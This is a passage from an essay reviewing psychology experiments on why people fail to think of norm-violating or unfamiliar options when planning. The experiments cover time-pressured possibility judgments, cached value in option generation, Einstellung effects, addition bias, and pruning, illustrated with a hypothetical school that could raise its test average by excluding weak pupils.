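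The confusion also runs in the other direction. Shtulman and Phillips found that young children tended to call impossible and improbable events wrong and deserving of punishment. These children had probably not yet learned to distinguish what doesn't happen from what is bad. On this evidence, the adult default seems to be an early way of thinking that people learn to correct but fall back on when they have no time to do so.

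In 2013 Shtulman and Lester Tong found that adults who judged more extraordinary events to be possible also tended to judge more extraordinary actions to be permissible. The same may be true of people making plans, but the correlation can't show whether they also think of more options.

### What a hurried "impossible" means

Participants with a second and a half to press a key might use "impossible" to mean "not allowed", just as a parent says "you can't hit your sister" while knowing that the child is able to. If so, the results are evidence about how English speakers use the word rather than about what people overlook.

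Phillips and Cushman's second study doesn't remove this worry. Hurried answers about what Josh could, might or may do all came closer to answers about what he ought to do. This could be because morality limits people's sense of the possible, or because hurried people read each of these words as "ought".

The irrational actions are better evidence, because Josh is allowed to sell his own car and Emily is allowed to postpone the party. People who judge these actions impossible when rushed therefore can't be doing so because the actions aren't allowed. They could be doing so because the actions aren't sensible, and that explanation would cover the immoral actions too. Cushman himself came close to this reading when he told the Harvard Gazette that ordinary people judge possibility with a practical aim, and that for practical purposes it makes sense to call immoral and irrational acts impossible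 and concentrate on the rest.

Acierno and colleagues found something similar when they asked moral questions directly. They had 584 participants judge the same 240 actions in one of five ways, such as whether an action would be morally acceptable, would be okay to do, or should be done. For immoral actions, the average correlation between answers to any two questions was only 0.23 when participants had time to reflect, but 0.83 under time pressure.

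Haste did not make the immoral actions seem less permissible, so people evidently don't need more than 1.5 seconds to see that an act is wrong. It did make people more likely to call improbable, irrational and physically impossible actions impermissible. The shift was biggest for improbable actions, such as Emily finding a nut-free cake in the house, although there is nothing wrong with finding a cake. People in a hurry seem to confuse what is permissible with what is possible, and vice versa.

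The moral answers also matched the hurried answers about possibility better than the reflective ones. The researchers ran a separate comparison for each of the five moral questions within each of the five classes of action. The hurried moral answers correlated significantly with the hurried answers about possibility in 21 of the 25 comparisons, while the reflective moral answers did so in only 11.

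Acierno and colleagues explain this by the principle that "ought implies can". If Emily can't do something, it isn't true that she ought to do it, so a person who treats an action as impossible by default will also judge by default that she shouldn't do it. Many philosophers accept the principle, but ordinary people may not. *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* describes experiments in which people attributed moral duties to others whether or not they could fulfil them, and considered ability only when assigning blame. The correlations still hold, but these results suggest that people may not be reasoning from "can't" to "shouldn't". They may instead be answering both questions from one quick impression of whether an action is a good idea.

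Guessing by hurried participants does not explain the full pattern of results. Suppose they guessed on 60 percent of the trials and otherwise answered as they would on reflection. The rate of "impossible" answers for immoral actions would then rise from 25 percent to 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 50 = 40 percent, which is close to what Phillips reported. But the rate for ordinary actions would rise from, say, 5 percent to 32 percent, and it hardly changed. Guessing would also have weakened the correlations between different questions, but they grew stronger. Hurried participants were also slightly more willing to call physically impossible events possible, so they were not simply answering "impossible" to everything.

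Guessing could still play a part if people guess mainly on the difficult items. Sneaking onto a train takes longer to judge than taking a taxi, because participants have to notice that the act is wrong and then set that aside, and some will run out of time before they finish. But someone guessing between two answers would choose "impossible" only about half the time, so guessing does not easily explain cases where most hurried participants called an action impossible.

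Under either reading, a person who calls an option impossible can have overlooked it. A teacher who says "we can't" may sincerely believe that the phone calls couldn't be made, or may mean "what a dreadful idea", and in both cases has not considered how the option would score. The exception is a participant who sees at once that sneaking onto a train would get Josh to the airport, but calls it impossible as a way of condemning it. Experimenters could look for such people by asking, under the same deadline, whether each action would get Josh to his flight.

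### Watching for harm from other people

People can imagine immoral acts, which is why they lock their bicycles. According to Medical Xpress' *The impossibility of immorality* (2017), Cushman and Phillips suggested that people switch between two ways of evaluating the world. The first is constrained by morality, and people use it to govern their own actions and to think about those of people close to them. The second lets them contemplate immoral behaviour in others, because someone who never considered that anything bad could happen to them would be in danger.

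Cushman thought that the first mode, treating a wrong act as impossible, might help people behave well, since an act may start to look tempting once they admit it is possible. The Harvard Gazette gives the example of a hungry office worker who sees a candy bar on a co-worker's desk. If the worker's immediate response is that taking it isn't possible, there is no temptation to resist.

None of the three studies tested for a second mode, and the idea doesn't quite fit their results. Josh is a stranger to the participants, so one might expect them to use the mode for strangers. Perhaps they took his side because the story is told from his point of view and gives them his problem to solve. A study could test this by telling Emily's story from the point of view of the allergic child's father, who has good reason to wonder whether she might lie about the nuts. If this explanation is right, hurried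 participants who read his version should call the lie possible more often.

The suggestion resembles Arbital's answer to the chess player's problem, which is to find unwelcome moves by adopting the opponent's point of view. It adds a guess that people do this without being told to when they feel threatened. An education official who distrusts the schools might easily predict the exclusion, while one who used to be a teacher and thinks of the staff as colleagues might predict tutoring. But the exclusion harms the pupils, not the official, so even the distrustful official might not be on guard against it.

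### Judging an option and thinking of one

Participants in all these experiments read the immoral action on a screen and didn't have to think of it themselves. The results therefore bear directly on the teacher who dismisses the exclusion, but only indirectly on the teacher who never thinks of it. Phillips and colleagues concluded from their review that likely and generally valuable actions come to mind by default, which would connect the two cases. But that is a claim about how people generate options, and these experiments can't confirm it because participants only pressed a key in response to options they were given.

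The effect could be larger when people have to come up with the options themselves, because an idea that seems impossible when they read it is unlikely to occur to them unprompted. It could also be smaller, because Josh's immoral options had no particular advantage. He can hail a taxi instead of sneaking onto a train, so the people judging his options had no reason to look past their first reaction. The exclusion beats tutoring by 7 points, which gives a teacher who is desperate for those points a reason to look past hers.

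The default is also too weak to explain on its own why a whole staff misses an option, although it could explain why one planner does. Suppose that someone at a meeting of five teachers mentions the exclusion, and that each of the five has an even chance of dismissing it as impossible. If they react independently, the chance that all five dismiss it is (1/2)⁵, or about 3 percent. For the whole staff to miss it, the teachers' reactions would have to depend on each other, as they would if one person said "we can't do that" aloud and the rest moved on to the next item. Actions also differ from the average, and nearly everybody may treat some of them as impossible.

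The effect is also brief. Participants who waited a second and a half before answering called three quarters of the immoral actions possible, and people can revise their moral reactions quickly as well. According to the review *Imaginative Thought*, imagining alternatives can immediately change a moral judgment, so that even a completely unacceptable action seems neutral. But participants in an experiment reconsider an action because somebody has asked them about it. When a teacher dismisses the exclusion at a staff meeting, the meeting moves on to other items, and probably nobody will ask her whether it was really impossible.

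## Experiments on which options come to mind

To learn which options occur to people unaided, an experimenter has to set an open problem and then find out what they considered. Morris, Phillips and colleagues did this nine times in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, with problems about dinners and the months of the year. They propose that options come to mind according to how well they have usually turned out, even when the current goal calls for something else. This is a more specific version of the claim that people search in order of preference.

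### Cached and context-specific value

A cook with a vegetarian guest can work out that steak would be a bad dinner tonight. This judgment is the steak's *context-specific value*. The cook also has a stored impression, built up over many earlier dinners, that steak is good. This *cached value* stays the same when the guest is a vegetarian. Looking it up takes almost no effort, while working out a context-specific value takes time for every option.

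Researchers have usually treated habit and planning as competing for control of what a person does. Morris and colleagues propose that people use them in turn. In their model, a person first calls to mind a small number, K, of options, each with a probability proportional to its cached value. The person then works out how valuable each of the K options is in the specific context and uses those values to choose among them. The cook thinks of steak, roast chicken and mushroom risotto because she likes all three, and she serves the risotto. Lentil curry might have pleased the guest more, but the cook has never cared for lentils, so she probably won't think of it. Yudkowsky's argument depended on a quick sign of an option's quality, and the curry's low cached value is such a sign.

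As an example with invented numbers, suppose a teacher could think of 1,000 actions, and keeping weak pupils at home has a tenth of the average weight because the teacher finds it distasteful. Each time an action comes to mind, the chance that it is this one is 0.1 / 1,000, or 0.01 percent. If four actions come to mind, the chance that this is one of them is about 0.04 percent, or one in 2,500. An action of average weight would have a chance of about 0.4 percent, so most of the difficulty comes from the number of competing actions. The teacher's distaste reduces the chance by another factor of ten.

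### Why a short list pays

Morris and colleagues ran a simulation to find out when such a system would be worth having. Each simulated agent had 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Checking an action's context-specific value took 1 unit, performing an action took 25, and using cached values took none. An agent that checked every action could act only once, but would choose the best action. An agent that relied on habit alone could act 41 times. One that checked five options before each action could act about 34 times.

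The best list length depended on how closely cached values matched context-specific ones. The researchers tried correlations of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. At a correlation of 1, agents earned the most by relying on habit alone, because the option with the highest cached value was always the best choice. At the lower correlations, they earned the most with lists of 2 to 12 options. Checking all 1,000 options was never best, and lists based on cached value always did much better than random ones.

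This approach is efficient, but it can miss the best option. On the simulation's assumptions, when the correlation is 0.5, the 12 actions with the highest cached values include the best action only about a quarter of the time. This is a rough estimate for an option that people have no particular reason to think is bad. An option they have learned to regard as bad would be among the 12 much less often.

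The simulation also differs from the model as first stated, because its agents took the K options with the highest cached value instead of drawing options at random in proportion to cached value. The exclusion would therefore never appear on a short list but would certainly appear on a long enough one, whereas with random draws it could appear at any point but rarely would. The researchers make no strong claim about which version is right, so their model doesn't settle whether Yudkowsky's low-ranking options come to mind late or only rarely.

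Considering only a few options works well when someone makes many small decisions. The researchers excluded once-in-a-lifetime choices, such as where to go to college, and they found that checking every option became nearly as good when there were only 20 options and acting used a lot of resources. A school that could close after one bad set of results has good reason to think for longer than a cook does. The simulation can't show whether the school's staff would then think differently or just draw a few more options from the same source.

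### Dinner after dental surgery

To test the model, the researchers needed situations in which people's usual favourites would be poor choices. In the first study, they asked people to imagine that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid seeds, moist foods, and anything that needed much chewing. Participants had 30 seconds to decide what to cook for dinner. They then listed every food that had come to mind, including any they had rejected at once, and rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they generally liked it and how well it suited the restrictions.

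Among the 185 people in the analysis, 66 percent of the foods that came to mind were above the midpoint for general liking and 13 percent were below it. For suitability, 49 percent were above the midpoint and 33 percent were below it, so people had thought of a fair number of foods they couldn't eat. However, 85 percent of the foods they chose were above the midpoint for suitability. Once a food had come to mind, how much people generally liked it made no detectable difference to whether they chose it.

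Another study asked people to cook for a friend on crutches, who was allergic to seeds and disliked moist or chewy food. The instructions said that the cook would not eat any of it. Even so, the cook's general liking for a food predicted whether it came to mind better than the food's suitability for the friend did (standardised coefficients of 0.57 and 0.17). Of the nine studies, this one most closely resembles planning for another person's goal. But most people's friends have roughly the same tastes as they do, and people know how to cook their own favourites, so some of these cooks may have been thinking of the friend after all.

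When the researchers repeated the dental study and asked how often people ate each food, general liking remained the best predictor of which foods came to mind, at 0.34, compared with 0.12 for frequency and 0.10 for suitability. They measured frequency because people tend to eat what they like, so liked foods might come to mind only because they are familiar. The analysis included only 105 people, and the effect of suitability on their final choice fell just short of statistical significance.

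These results depend on people accurately remembering what they had thought of a minute earlier. Morris and colleagues chose this method because asking people to think aloud might have changed their thinking. In a pilot with 599 people, participants reported an average of 3.7 foods, about as many as in earlier research on shoppers. They reported slightly more when they had longer to decide, about 0.7 more foods for 20 extra seconds on the fitted line. However, people who have forgotten what they thought of may fill the gaps with foods they like, which would produce the same pattern.

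There is also no complete list of the foods people could have thought of. If people consider most dinners above average, an unbiased search would produce mostly liked foods.

### Months worth points

The months of the year avoid that problem because there are only twelve. In the fourth study, the researchers randomly assigned each month a value between 1 and 12 points for each participant. Over 132 trials, participants chose between two months at a time and collected the points, which counted towards a bonus. Then, in an unrelated task, they had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter came late in the alphabet. Later letters earned more money, so the best answer was May, which earned 25 cents. Participants knew the old points no longer mattered. Afterwards, they reported which months had come to mind.

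Months that had been worth more points came to mind more often, although the effect was small. Going from 1 point to 12 multiplied the odds of a month coming to mind by an estimated 1.4 or so, and by about 1.3 in a preregistered replication. Among the months that came to mind, old points had no detectable effect on which one people chose. Because points were assigned to months at random, this is much better evidence than the dinners that value itself affects what people think of.

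A factor of 1.4 is much smaller than the factor of ten in the teacher example. The real effect on a teacher could be much larger, though nobody has measured it, because a few minutes of earning points for "August" is weak training compared with a lifetime of learning how to treat children.

The sixth study tested whether months came to mind because of their value or because participants had chosen them often. Some months were worth the same number of points, but the researchers arranged the pairs so that participants chose some about 13 times and others about 6. The months chosen more often were not significantly more likely to come to mind later.

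Across these studies, the very worst months, like the best, came to mind more often than the mediocre ones, which doesn't fit the idea of a simple filter. Morris and colleagues attribute this to salience, since anything extreme for its kind stands out. If norms work the same way, a teacher might think of something outrageous, such as changing the pupils' answers after the test, but miss the merely shabby option of making five phone calls to parents.

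The seventh study was the largest, with 1,787 of the 3,972 people in the analysis. It tested whether the valuable months came to mind only because 12 is further from zero than 1. Half the participants gained points as before. The other half started with 2,000 points and lost between 1 and 12 each time, so their best month was the one that lost them the fewest points. If distance from zero were the whole explanation, this second group should have thought most often of the months that lost them the most.

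Value had a clear effect on which months came to mind among people who gained points, but no detectable effect among those who lost them. The researchers suggest that only gains may affect what comes to mind, or that a tendency to think of good options (the smallest losses) may have cancelled out a tendency to think of extreme ones (the largest losses). The difference between gains and losses matters here because people mostly associate norm-violating options with harm. The month studies show that people think less often of options that earned fewer points, but none of them trained people on a mixture of gains and losses. What a teacher has learned about kind and unkind ways of running a school is closer to such a mixture.

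### Naming the worst option

In the last two studies, the goal was the reverse of people's usual preferences. If people could search by whatever the task required, they should be able to look for bad options as easily as good ones, just as a car buyer can look at cars over or under $20,000 with equal ease. But if cached value determines what comes to mind, good options should keep appearing even when they are the worst answers.

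In the eighth study, participants imagined that someone had offered to cook them dinner. Half said which meal they would most want, and half said which they would least want. Both groups then listed every meal that had come to mind and rated how much they generally liked each one. The researchers counted intrusions, meaning liked meals that occurred to people looking for a bad one and disliked meals that occurred to people looking for a good one.

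Among the 387 people in the analysis, liked foods were more than six times as likely to come to mind during the search for a bad meal as disliked foods were during the search for a good one. People understood the question and could identify bad meals once they had thought of some. Of those asked for the worst meal, 76 percent chose the worst one on their list, while 73 percent of those asked for the best meal chose the best one.

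The size of this difference is hard to trust because the instructions told people to keep to normal meals that someone would reasonably cook, and people tend to like normal meals. Someone who picked normal meals at random would therefore name many liked foods and few disliked ones, whatever the question. The researchers acknowledge that an excess of liked foods could produce the result, which is why they ran the ninth study with months.

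That study began with the same 132 training trials, except that each month's points varied around an average. Participants then had to name either the best or the worst month from the training. Half the months were good and half were bad, so participants would not think of good months more often simply because there were more of them. Good months again came to mind more often during the search for the worst month than bad months did during the search for the best.

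The evidence here is much weaker than the pooled result suggests. The researchers collected the data in two runs. In the first, with 135 people, the odds of an intrusion were about three times as high for those seeking the worst month, a highly significant difference. In the second, with 260 people, the odds were only about 1.25 times as high, and the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.18). Pooling the runs gives an odds ratio of about 1.65. Morris and colleagues report all of this and describe the study as preliminary. They calculate that a study the size of the second run would have only a 60 percent chance of detecting the pooled effect if it were real. But the smaller run raised the pooled estimate considerably, so a new study would probably find an effect closer to the larger run's.

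Practice is another, more ordinary explanation for the intrusions. During training, participants had spent 132 trials looking for the better of two months. When the researchers asked for the worst, some participants may have started looking for good months out of habit and then corrected themselves. A general habit of searching for good things may be enough for the theory, but it needn't involve a stored value for each month.

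If these results carry over to norms, people should keep thinking of kind options even when they deliberately look for something monstrous, as Swift did. A teacher asked to name the cruellest way to raise the average would probably still think of tutoring. Because she would come up with only three or four ideas, each kind idea would take the place of a cruel one. She would probably find a cruel option anyway, just as most people in the eighth study managed to name a bad dinner.

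The teacher's actual task is less extreme, because raising the average is not the opposite of what she wants. The study with the letters of the months is a closer parallel, because the old points were unrelated to the new goal, and the effect in that study was small.

### Memory as a rival explanation

People may also fail to think of an option because nothing in memory leads them to it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) built a model based on this idea in *Retrieval-constrained valuation* and used it to predict what people would choose without a list of options.

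In one study, 2,811 people chose an item from one of six categories, such as fast food chains, fruit or running shoes. Some participants saw a menu of 12 to 14 items, and others typed in an answer. Those without a menu more often chose McDonald's, apples and salmon, which a separate group of 256 people readily recalled when asked to name as many members of a category as they could.

In this model, a person recalls a list of items and then chooses one from it. The chance of choosing an item is the chance of recalling a given list times the chance of choosing the item from that list, summed over all possible lists. Suppose everyone prefers chain A to chain B, and everyone recalls B, but only half of them recall A. Everyone would choose A from a menu, but without one, the half who don't recall A choose B. People can't choose an option more often than they recall it, however well it serves the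 goal.

Zhang and colleagues used the naming task to estimate how easily people recalled each item, and the choices with a menu to estimate how much people liked it. They then predicted the choices without a menu, which they had not used to build the model. The table gives the share of variation in those choices that each version of the model explained.

| What the prediction used | Fast food chains | Average of six categories |
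|---|---|---|
| Liking only | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Recall only | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Recall, then liking | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The model treats recall as a walk through associated ideas, in which each item reminds a person of the next. Preference doesn't directly affect this walk. Items that people liked were easier to recall, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.84 depending on the category, but the model doesn't account for this link.

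Cached value is therefore harder to distinguish from the rival explanation than it seems. The month experiments show that rewarding an item makes people more likely to think of it. This could be because the mind searches by value or because rewards strengthen memories. The last two studies can't tell these explanations apart, because if good months are easier to remember, they would also come to mind when someone is looking for the worst month. Both explanations predict the same short list for the teacher. Their predictions would differ if she heard about an exclusion elsewhere and strongly disapproved of it. Her memory of the story would make the option easier to recall, while her low opinion of it would keep it off a list based on value.

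Zhang and colleagues limit their claims to familiar categories whose members people can name. They expect that ideas people must put together for a particular situation may need other mental processes. The idea of keeping five pupils at home for one morning is much more like these than like the name of a restaurant.

### Likely and good

Value and familiarity may both affect which options come to mind. In *What Comes to Mind?*, Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018) describe the thoughts that occur to people as a mix of what's likely and what's good. In *Children use positive prescriptive information when asked to predict random samples*, Kominsky, Knobe and Bonawitz (2024) summarise earlier work with adults, which found that people asked for the first thing that comes to mind give an answer between the average and the ideal. For example, if pupils do ten hours of homework a week and someone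 thinks five would be ideal, the first number they think of might be seven or eight.

On this view, a common wrong, such as copying homework, should come to mind more easily than a rare one, such as the exclusion. If the filter were based purely on preferences, we would not expect this difference.

Kominsky and colleagues found that when children predicted the result of a random draw, their wishes, or what they had learned to call good, affected their predictions, though neither has any bearing on the result. This is close to the error Yudkowsky described.

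To explain this, Phillips and colleagues propose that people tend to consider actions that are generally useful in practice, whether they are planning, explaining what caused an event or making a moral judgment. They suggest that this bias mainly helps people make decisions, and that the other kinds of thinking use the same selection of actions. A post from the University of Cambridge quotes their conclusion that people's basic sense of which actions are possible is "a first draft of what we would choose".

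If they are right, an official who tries to predict what a school will do starts with what she would do herself, which is tutoring, though she may then revise her prediction. This would explain why a search designed for a person's own choices interferes with predictions about somebody else's, which the preference account had left unexplained.

The theory depends on the same process operating in all these tasks. The review's evidence for this is that the same kinds of action tend to come to mind in each. But separate processes could share that bias simply because likely and useful actions are worth thinking about in most situations.

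### How much people leave out

People also overlook many options that nobody would object to, and any explanation of why they overlook norm-violating ones has to allow for this. In the early 1980s, Charles Gettys and his colleagues at the University of Oklahoma studied how people come up with possible actions. In *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes*, Gettys (1983) argued that decision theory may have taken things in the wrong order by starting with the choice.

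Engelmann and Gettys (1983), in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, asked 12 graduate students in psychology how their own department could keep attracting talented and motivated graduate students. The students knew the subject well and had been told that a university committee would use their ideas. They worked for as long as they liked, most often about 90 minutes. When they said they had run out of ideas, the experimenter asked them to go on until they ran out again. Given another week, they added an average of 2.3 ideas each.

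After the researchers removed duplicates, the group's combined list contained 180 actions. The average student had thought of 26 of them, or about 14 percent, and individual totals ranged from 11 to 63. Students covered the broad categories much better. Most had at least one idea in every category, although three had none about life outside academic work. Two of the twelve had not thought of giving students more money, which the group later rated the most useful action.

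These results were good by the laboratory's standards. In an earlier study, undergraduates working on a different problem had produced an average of 12 actions. In another study, substantial payments improved neither the number nor the quality of ideas. When Engelmann and Gettys gave the graduate students a problem on which they had no special knowledge, they still did better than undergraduates. They also scored about twice as high on a test of thinking up alternative uses for things, so general inventiveness may explain more of their success than expertise does.

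A person who misses 86 percent of the actions that a dozen colleagues can think of will miss most norm-violating ones too, even with no bias against them. An experiment shows that norms matter only if people miss violations more often than harmless options that are equally useful and equally unusual. The Oklahoma group, which later published *An evaluation of human act generation performance* (Gettys, Pliske and colleagues, 1987), was not looking for this difference. Students in the 1983 study rated each action by its cost and by the number, quality and motivation of the students it would attract, so a brochure that exaggerated graduates' job prospects might have scored well on all four.

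### From foods to norms

No experiment published through 2026 appears to directly compare how often immoral options and equally useful harmless ones come to mind while people pursue a stated objective. The experiments on foods and months support the general mechanism, but its application to norms is an inference.

One difficulty with that inference is that cached values come from experience. People have eaten the foods they list, and the participants had earned points from every month. Most teachers have never kept a pupil away from a test, so they have no results to average. They would have to estimate the value from something similar, such as lying to parents or sending a child home as a punishment. Morris and colleagues mention social roles and cultural norms among the other influences on what comes to mind, but their model does not yet include them.

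Taken literally, the model also makes the odd prediction that cheating should still occur quickly to someone who cheated successfully for years and now sincerely regrets it, because its cached value remains high. The person's low opinion of cheating should then make it easy to reject. Someone who has always been honest should take longer to think of cheating, even if the two now disapprove of it equally. If the reformed cheat is no quicker, present moral attitudes matter more than past results, and the model would need another kind of value to explain why violations fail to come to mind.

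The method of asking people afterwards what they thought of would also need to change. People don't mind admitting they thought of soup after dental surgery, but a teacher might not admit to having thought of the exclusion. Zhang and colleagues' design avoids asking by comparing choices made with and without a menu, but putting the exclusion on a menu would again risk implying that it is permitted.

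## Experiments on familiar solutions and unpleasant steps

A teacher may fail to think of the exclusion for reasons unrelated to norms. She may already have a familiar method that works, or she may stop thinking a plan through when she reaches an unpleasant step. Psychologists have studied both causes with water jars, chess positions, Lego bricks and small sums of money. Nobody objects morally to the best solution in these problems, so these experiments give some idea of how often people miss good options when no norm is involved.

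### The longer way to measure water

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people worked out how to measure water with three jars. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) gives an example in which the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, pour 21 units into the middle-sized one, and then pour off 3 units twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100.

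In Luchins's water-jar experiments, people solved several problems in a row using the same steps. They then had to get 20 units from jars of 23, 49 and 3. The practised method works, because 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but filling the 23-unit jar and pouring off 3 is much easier. In one group of college freshmen, 77 percent of solutions to the first two problems of this kind used the longer method.

The next problem was to get 25 units from jars of 28, 76 and 3. The longer method leaves 42, so people had to find the shorter one, 28 − 3. Even after that, the freshmen used the longer method in at least 60 percent of their solutions to the next two problems that allowed both.

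The *Einstellung effect*, named after a German word for a mental set, is the tendency to keep using a familiar solution when a better one is available. Crooks and McNeil gave people between 0 and 40 practice problems and found that the more they were given, the less flexible they became. A teacher who has raised scores by tutoring for twenty years has had far more practice than that, and may also overlook other ways to raise them.

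However, the water-jar problems asked only for the right volume, which both methods produce. People who repeated the longer method lost a little time, whereas the staff who list only tutoring give up 7 points. A fairer comparison needs a problem in which the familiar solution scores worse on the stated objective.

### Where chess players look

Scientific American describes experiments in which master chess players had to reach checkmate as quickly as possible. They could use a well-known five-move sequence called smothered mate or a less familiar three-move one. Once they had recognised the smothered mate, they seemed unable to notice the faster solution. Players did find the faster solution on a nearly identical board, where the experimenters had moved one bishop so that smothered mate no longer worked.

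The players were therefore able to find the faster solution, but they missed it because a familiar one was also available. Staff at a meeting might similarly think of the exclusion more easily if there were no money for tutoring.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, tracked expert chess players' eye movements. Players who had found the familiar solution reported that they were looking for a better one, but they kept looking at the squares involved in the solution they already had. So a teacher may sincerely but wrongly say that the staff searched hard for alternatives to tutoring.

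Familiar solutions don't always hold people's attention. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, placed a familiar move in one part of the board and the best move in another. When the familiar move was good but not the best, players who chose it kept looking at it. When it was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and both groups gradually looked away from it.

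This suggests that teachers overlook exclusion because tutoring works, even though it adds only 3 points. Teachers whose tutoring has achieved nothing should be more likely to look for other options, even if they disapprove of exclusion just as strongly. The Chilean schools at risk of closure may have been in this position, although fear of closure is a simpler explanation of what they did.

### Copied flaws and extra bricks

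Seeing a single example can narrow the range of solutions people consider. In 1991 David Jansson and Steven Smith asked student designers for ideas for a car bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people, and a disposable, spill-proof coffee cup. They showed some of the students a picture of an existing solution with features that contradicted the instructions. Those students tended to repeat the flawed features, even when the experimenters had told them not to.

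*Exposure effects in design idea generation*, a study of sixteen senior engineering students, examines whether designers unconsciously conform to an example or are simply more likely to sample the ideas it contains. If sampling is the explanation, the ideas people think of depend on which example they have seen. A head teacher who circulates another school's improvement plan would then make its contents easier to think of, including an exclusion if the plan contained one.

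In the Lego experiment by Adams, Converse and colleagues, a general habit of adding things made the cheapest solution hard to find. Converse described the task in the University of Virginia's *When It Comes to Problem-Solving*. Participants earned $1 for altering a structure to hold a masonry brick above a toy figure's head, and paid 10 cents for each Lego brick they added. Most people first thought of putting three more bricks under the platform, which cost 30 cents. Removing the existing support was free and also worked, because the platform then rested on the base and still cleared the figure.

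Going by the counts in Science News Explores' *Most people will add something*, about one participant in five removed pieces only because they were reminded that doing so was free. Another two in five read the reminder and still paid for bricks, so either they didn't see how removal would work or they preferred to add.

In the school example, the exclusion is also a subtraction. Tutoring, practice papers, a new textbook and a free breakfast all add something, while keeping pupils at home removes their scores from the average. The staff could miss this option for the same reason that people missed the free Lego solution. A fair test of the role of norms would compare the exclusion with a harmless subtraction, such as dropping a weekly drill that confuses the pupils.

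People don't always find it harder to think of subtracting than adding. In the commentary *Adding is favoured over subtracting in problem solving* (2021), Meyvis and Yoon point out that when people imagine how a past event could have turned out differently, they more often undo something they did than add something they failed to do.

### A large loss on the way to a gain

None of the better solutions so far required an unpleasant step. Most teachers would find it unpleasant to phone a parent and suggest that a child stay at home, and the higher average comes only afterwards. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) studied plans in which an unpleasant step comes before a gain, but the step was losing money rather than doing something wrong.

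Their 46 volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen. From each box, two keys led to two other boxes, and each move gained or lost a fixed sum. The amounts were +140, +20 and −20 pence, plus a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 pence depending on the volunteer's group. The computer chose a starting box and a number of moves from 2 to 8, and volunteers tried to earn as much as possible over the whole sequence. With eight moves, there were 2⁸ = 256 possible sequences.

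Suppose a participant starts in box 3 with three moves. One route begins with the large loss, then loses 20 pence and gains 140. The best route that avoids the large loss totals −20 + 20 − 20 = −20 pence.

| Large loss | Total for the route through the loss | Total for the best route around it | Cost of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 pence | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| 100 pence | +20 | −20 | 40 |
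| 70 pence | +50 | −20 | 70 |

In the 140-pence group, participants reliably took the route around the loss, which cost them nothing. In the 70-pence group, they took the route through it. But when these three moves came at the end of a five-move sequence, participants tended to avoid the loss and missed the gain that followed it.

### How the researchers inferred pruning

Huys and colleagues suspected that participants were *pruning*, or dropping a line of planning without examining what follows from it. They couldn't observe this directly, so they fitted several mathematical models to participants' choices.

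The simplest model, in which people examine every sequence to the end, matched 77 percent of choices. In another model, people had some chance of stopping after each move and counted everything beyond that point as zero. The pruning model had one chance of stopping after a large loss and a different chance after any other move. With an added term for people's attraction to boxes that had usually paid well, it matched 91 percent of choices.

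For example, a route of −20, −100 and +140 earns 20 pence in total. A planner with a 20 percent chance of stopping after any move reaches the third move with probability 0.8 × 0.8, so the route seems to be worth −20 + 0.8 × (−100) + 0.64 × 140, or about −10 pence. A route of −20, +20 and −20 seems to be worth about −17, so the planner correctly prefers the route with the large loss. If the chance of stopping after a large loss rises to 60 percent, that route seems to be worth −20 + 0.8 × (−100) + 0.8 × 0.4 × 140, or about −55, and the planner chooses the worse one.

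For 40 of the 46 participants, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than after other moves. That chance did not differ detectably between the groups, although avoiding the loss cost some groups money and others nothing. Huys and colleagues concluded that pruning is a reflex that occurs regardless of its consequences. They compared it to pigeons that keep pecking a light associated with food even when every peck cancels the food. With only 15 or 16 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

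People might also examine the whole route and reject it because they hate large losses. Someone who felt a loss of 100 pence as a loss of 240 would reject the same routes without pruning anything. The researchers therefore fitted models in which each person could give every amount its own weight, and adding pruning still improved the fit.

This makes pruning the better explanation of the choices, but the choices don't show what participants were thinking. A participant who noticed the 140 pence behind a loss but gave it little weight would have chosen much the same as one who never looked past the loss. In the terms used for the teachers, the first participant rejected the option after considering its score, but the model would still classify this as pruning.

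### Later studies of pruning

Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, repeated the task with 30 depressed and 31 healthy people. They estimated that healthy participants stopped at a large loss about 60 percent of the time. Depressed participants pruned to a similar extent, and their pruning was unrelated to the severity of their symptoms, although the 2012 study had linked pruning to mild depressive symptoms in healthy people.

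In this sample, a gain of 140 pence mattered about three times as much to people as a loss of 140, so an exaggerated dislike of losses can't explain why they avoided the losses. But Faulkner and colleagues used only the 140-pence version, in which avoiding the loss costs nothing. Their results confirm that people prune, but don't show whether they still do so when it costs them money.

*Computational Mechanisms Underlying Multi-Step Planning Deficits in Methamphetamine Use Disorder*, a 2024 preprint by Lavalley, Mehta and colleagues, provides better evidence on that point because its version of the task had a large loss of 70 points. The researchers tested 49 healthy people and 40 in treatment for methamphetamine use, with sequences of three to five moves. A model with pruning again explained the choices best, and people who pruned more won fewer points.

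When the best route included a large loss, men found it on about 33 percent of trials and women on about 21 percent. Someone pressing keys at random would choose any particular route on 3 to 13 percent of trials. Even when the best route contained no large loss, accuracy fell as the sequences got longer, so pruning did not cause every failure.

The healthy participants' average chance of stopping at a large loss was 0.36, noticeably lower than in Faulkner and colleagues' study. This could mean that people prune less when pruning leaves them worse off, which would suggest that it isn't a blind reflex. But the tasks also differed in other ways, including the length of the sequences.

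Pruning can be a sensible way to save effort. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* analyzes where a planner should look next in the same task. A route that starts with a large loss needs a large gain just to catch up, so it is reasonable to examine other routes first. The mistake is to leave it out when there is time to return to it. Consistent with this, Lavalley and colleagues found that people who scored well on a test of resisting an intuitive but wrong answer pruned less.

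### Separating familiarity from aversion

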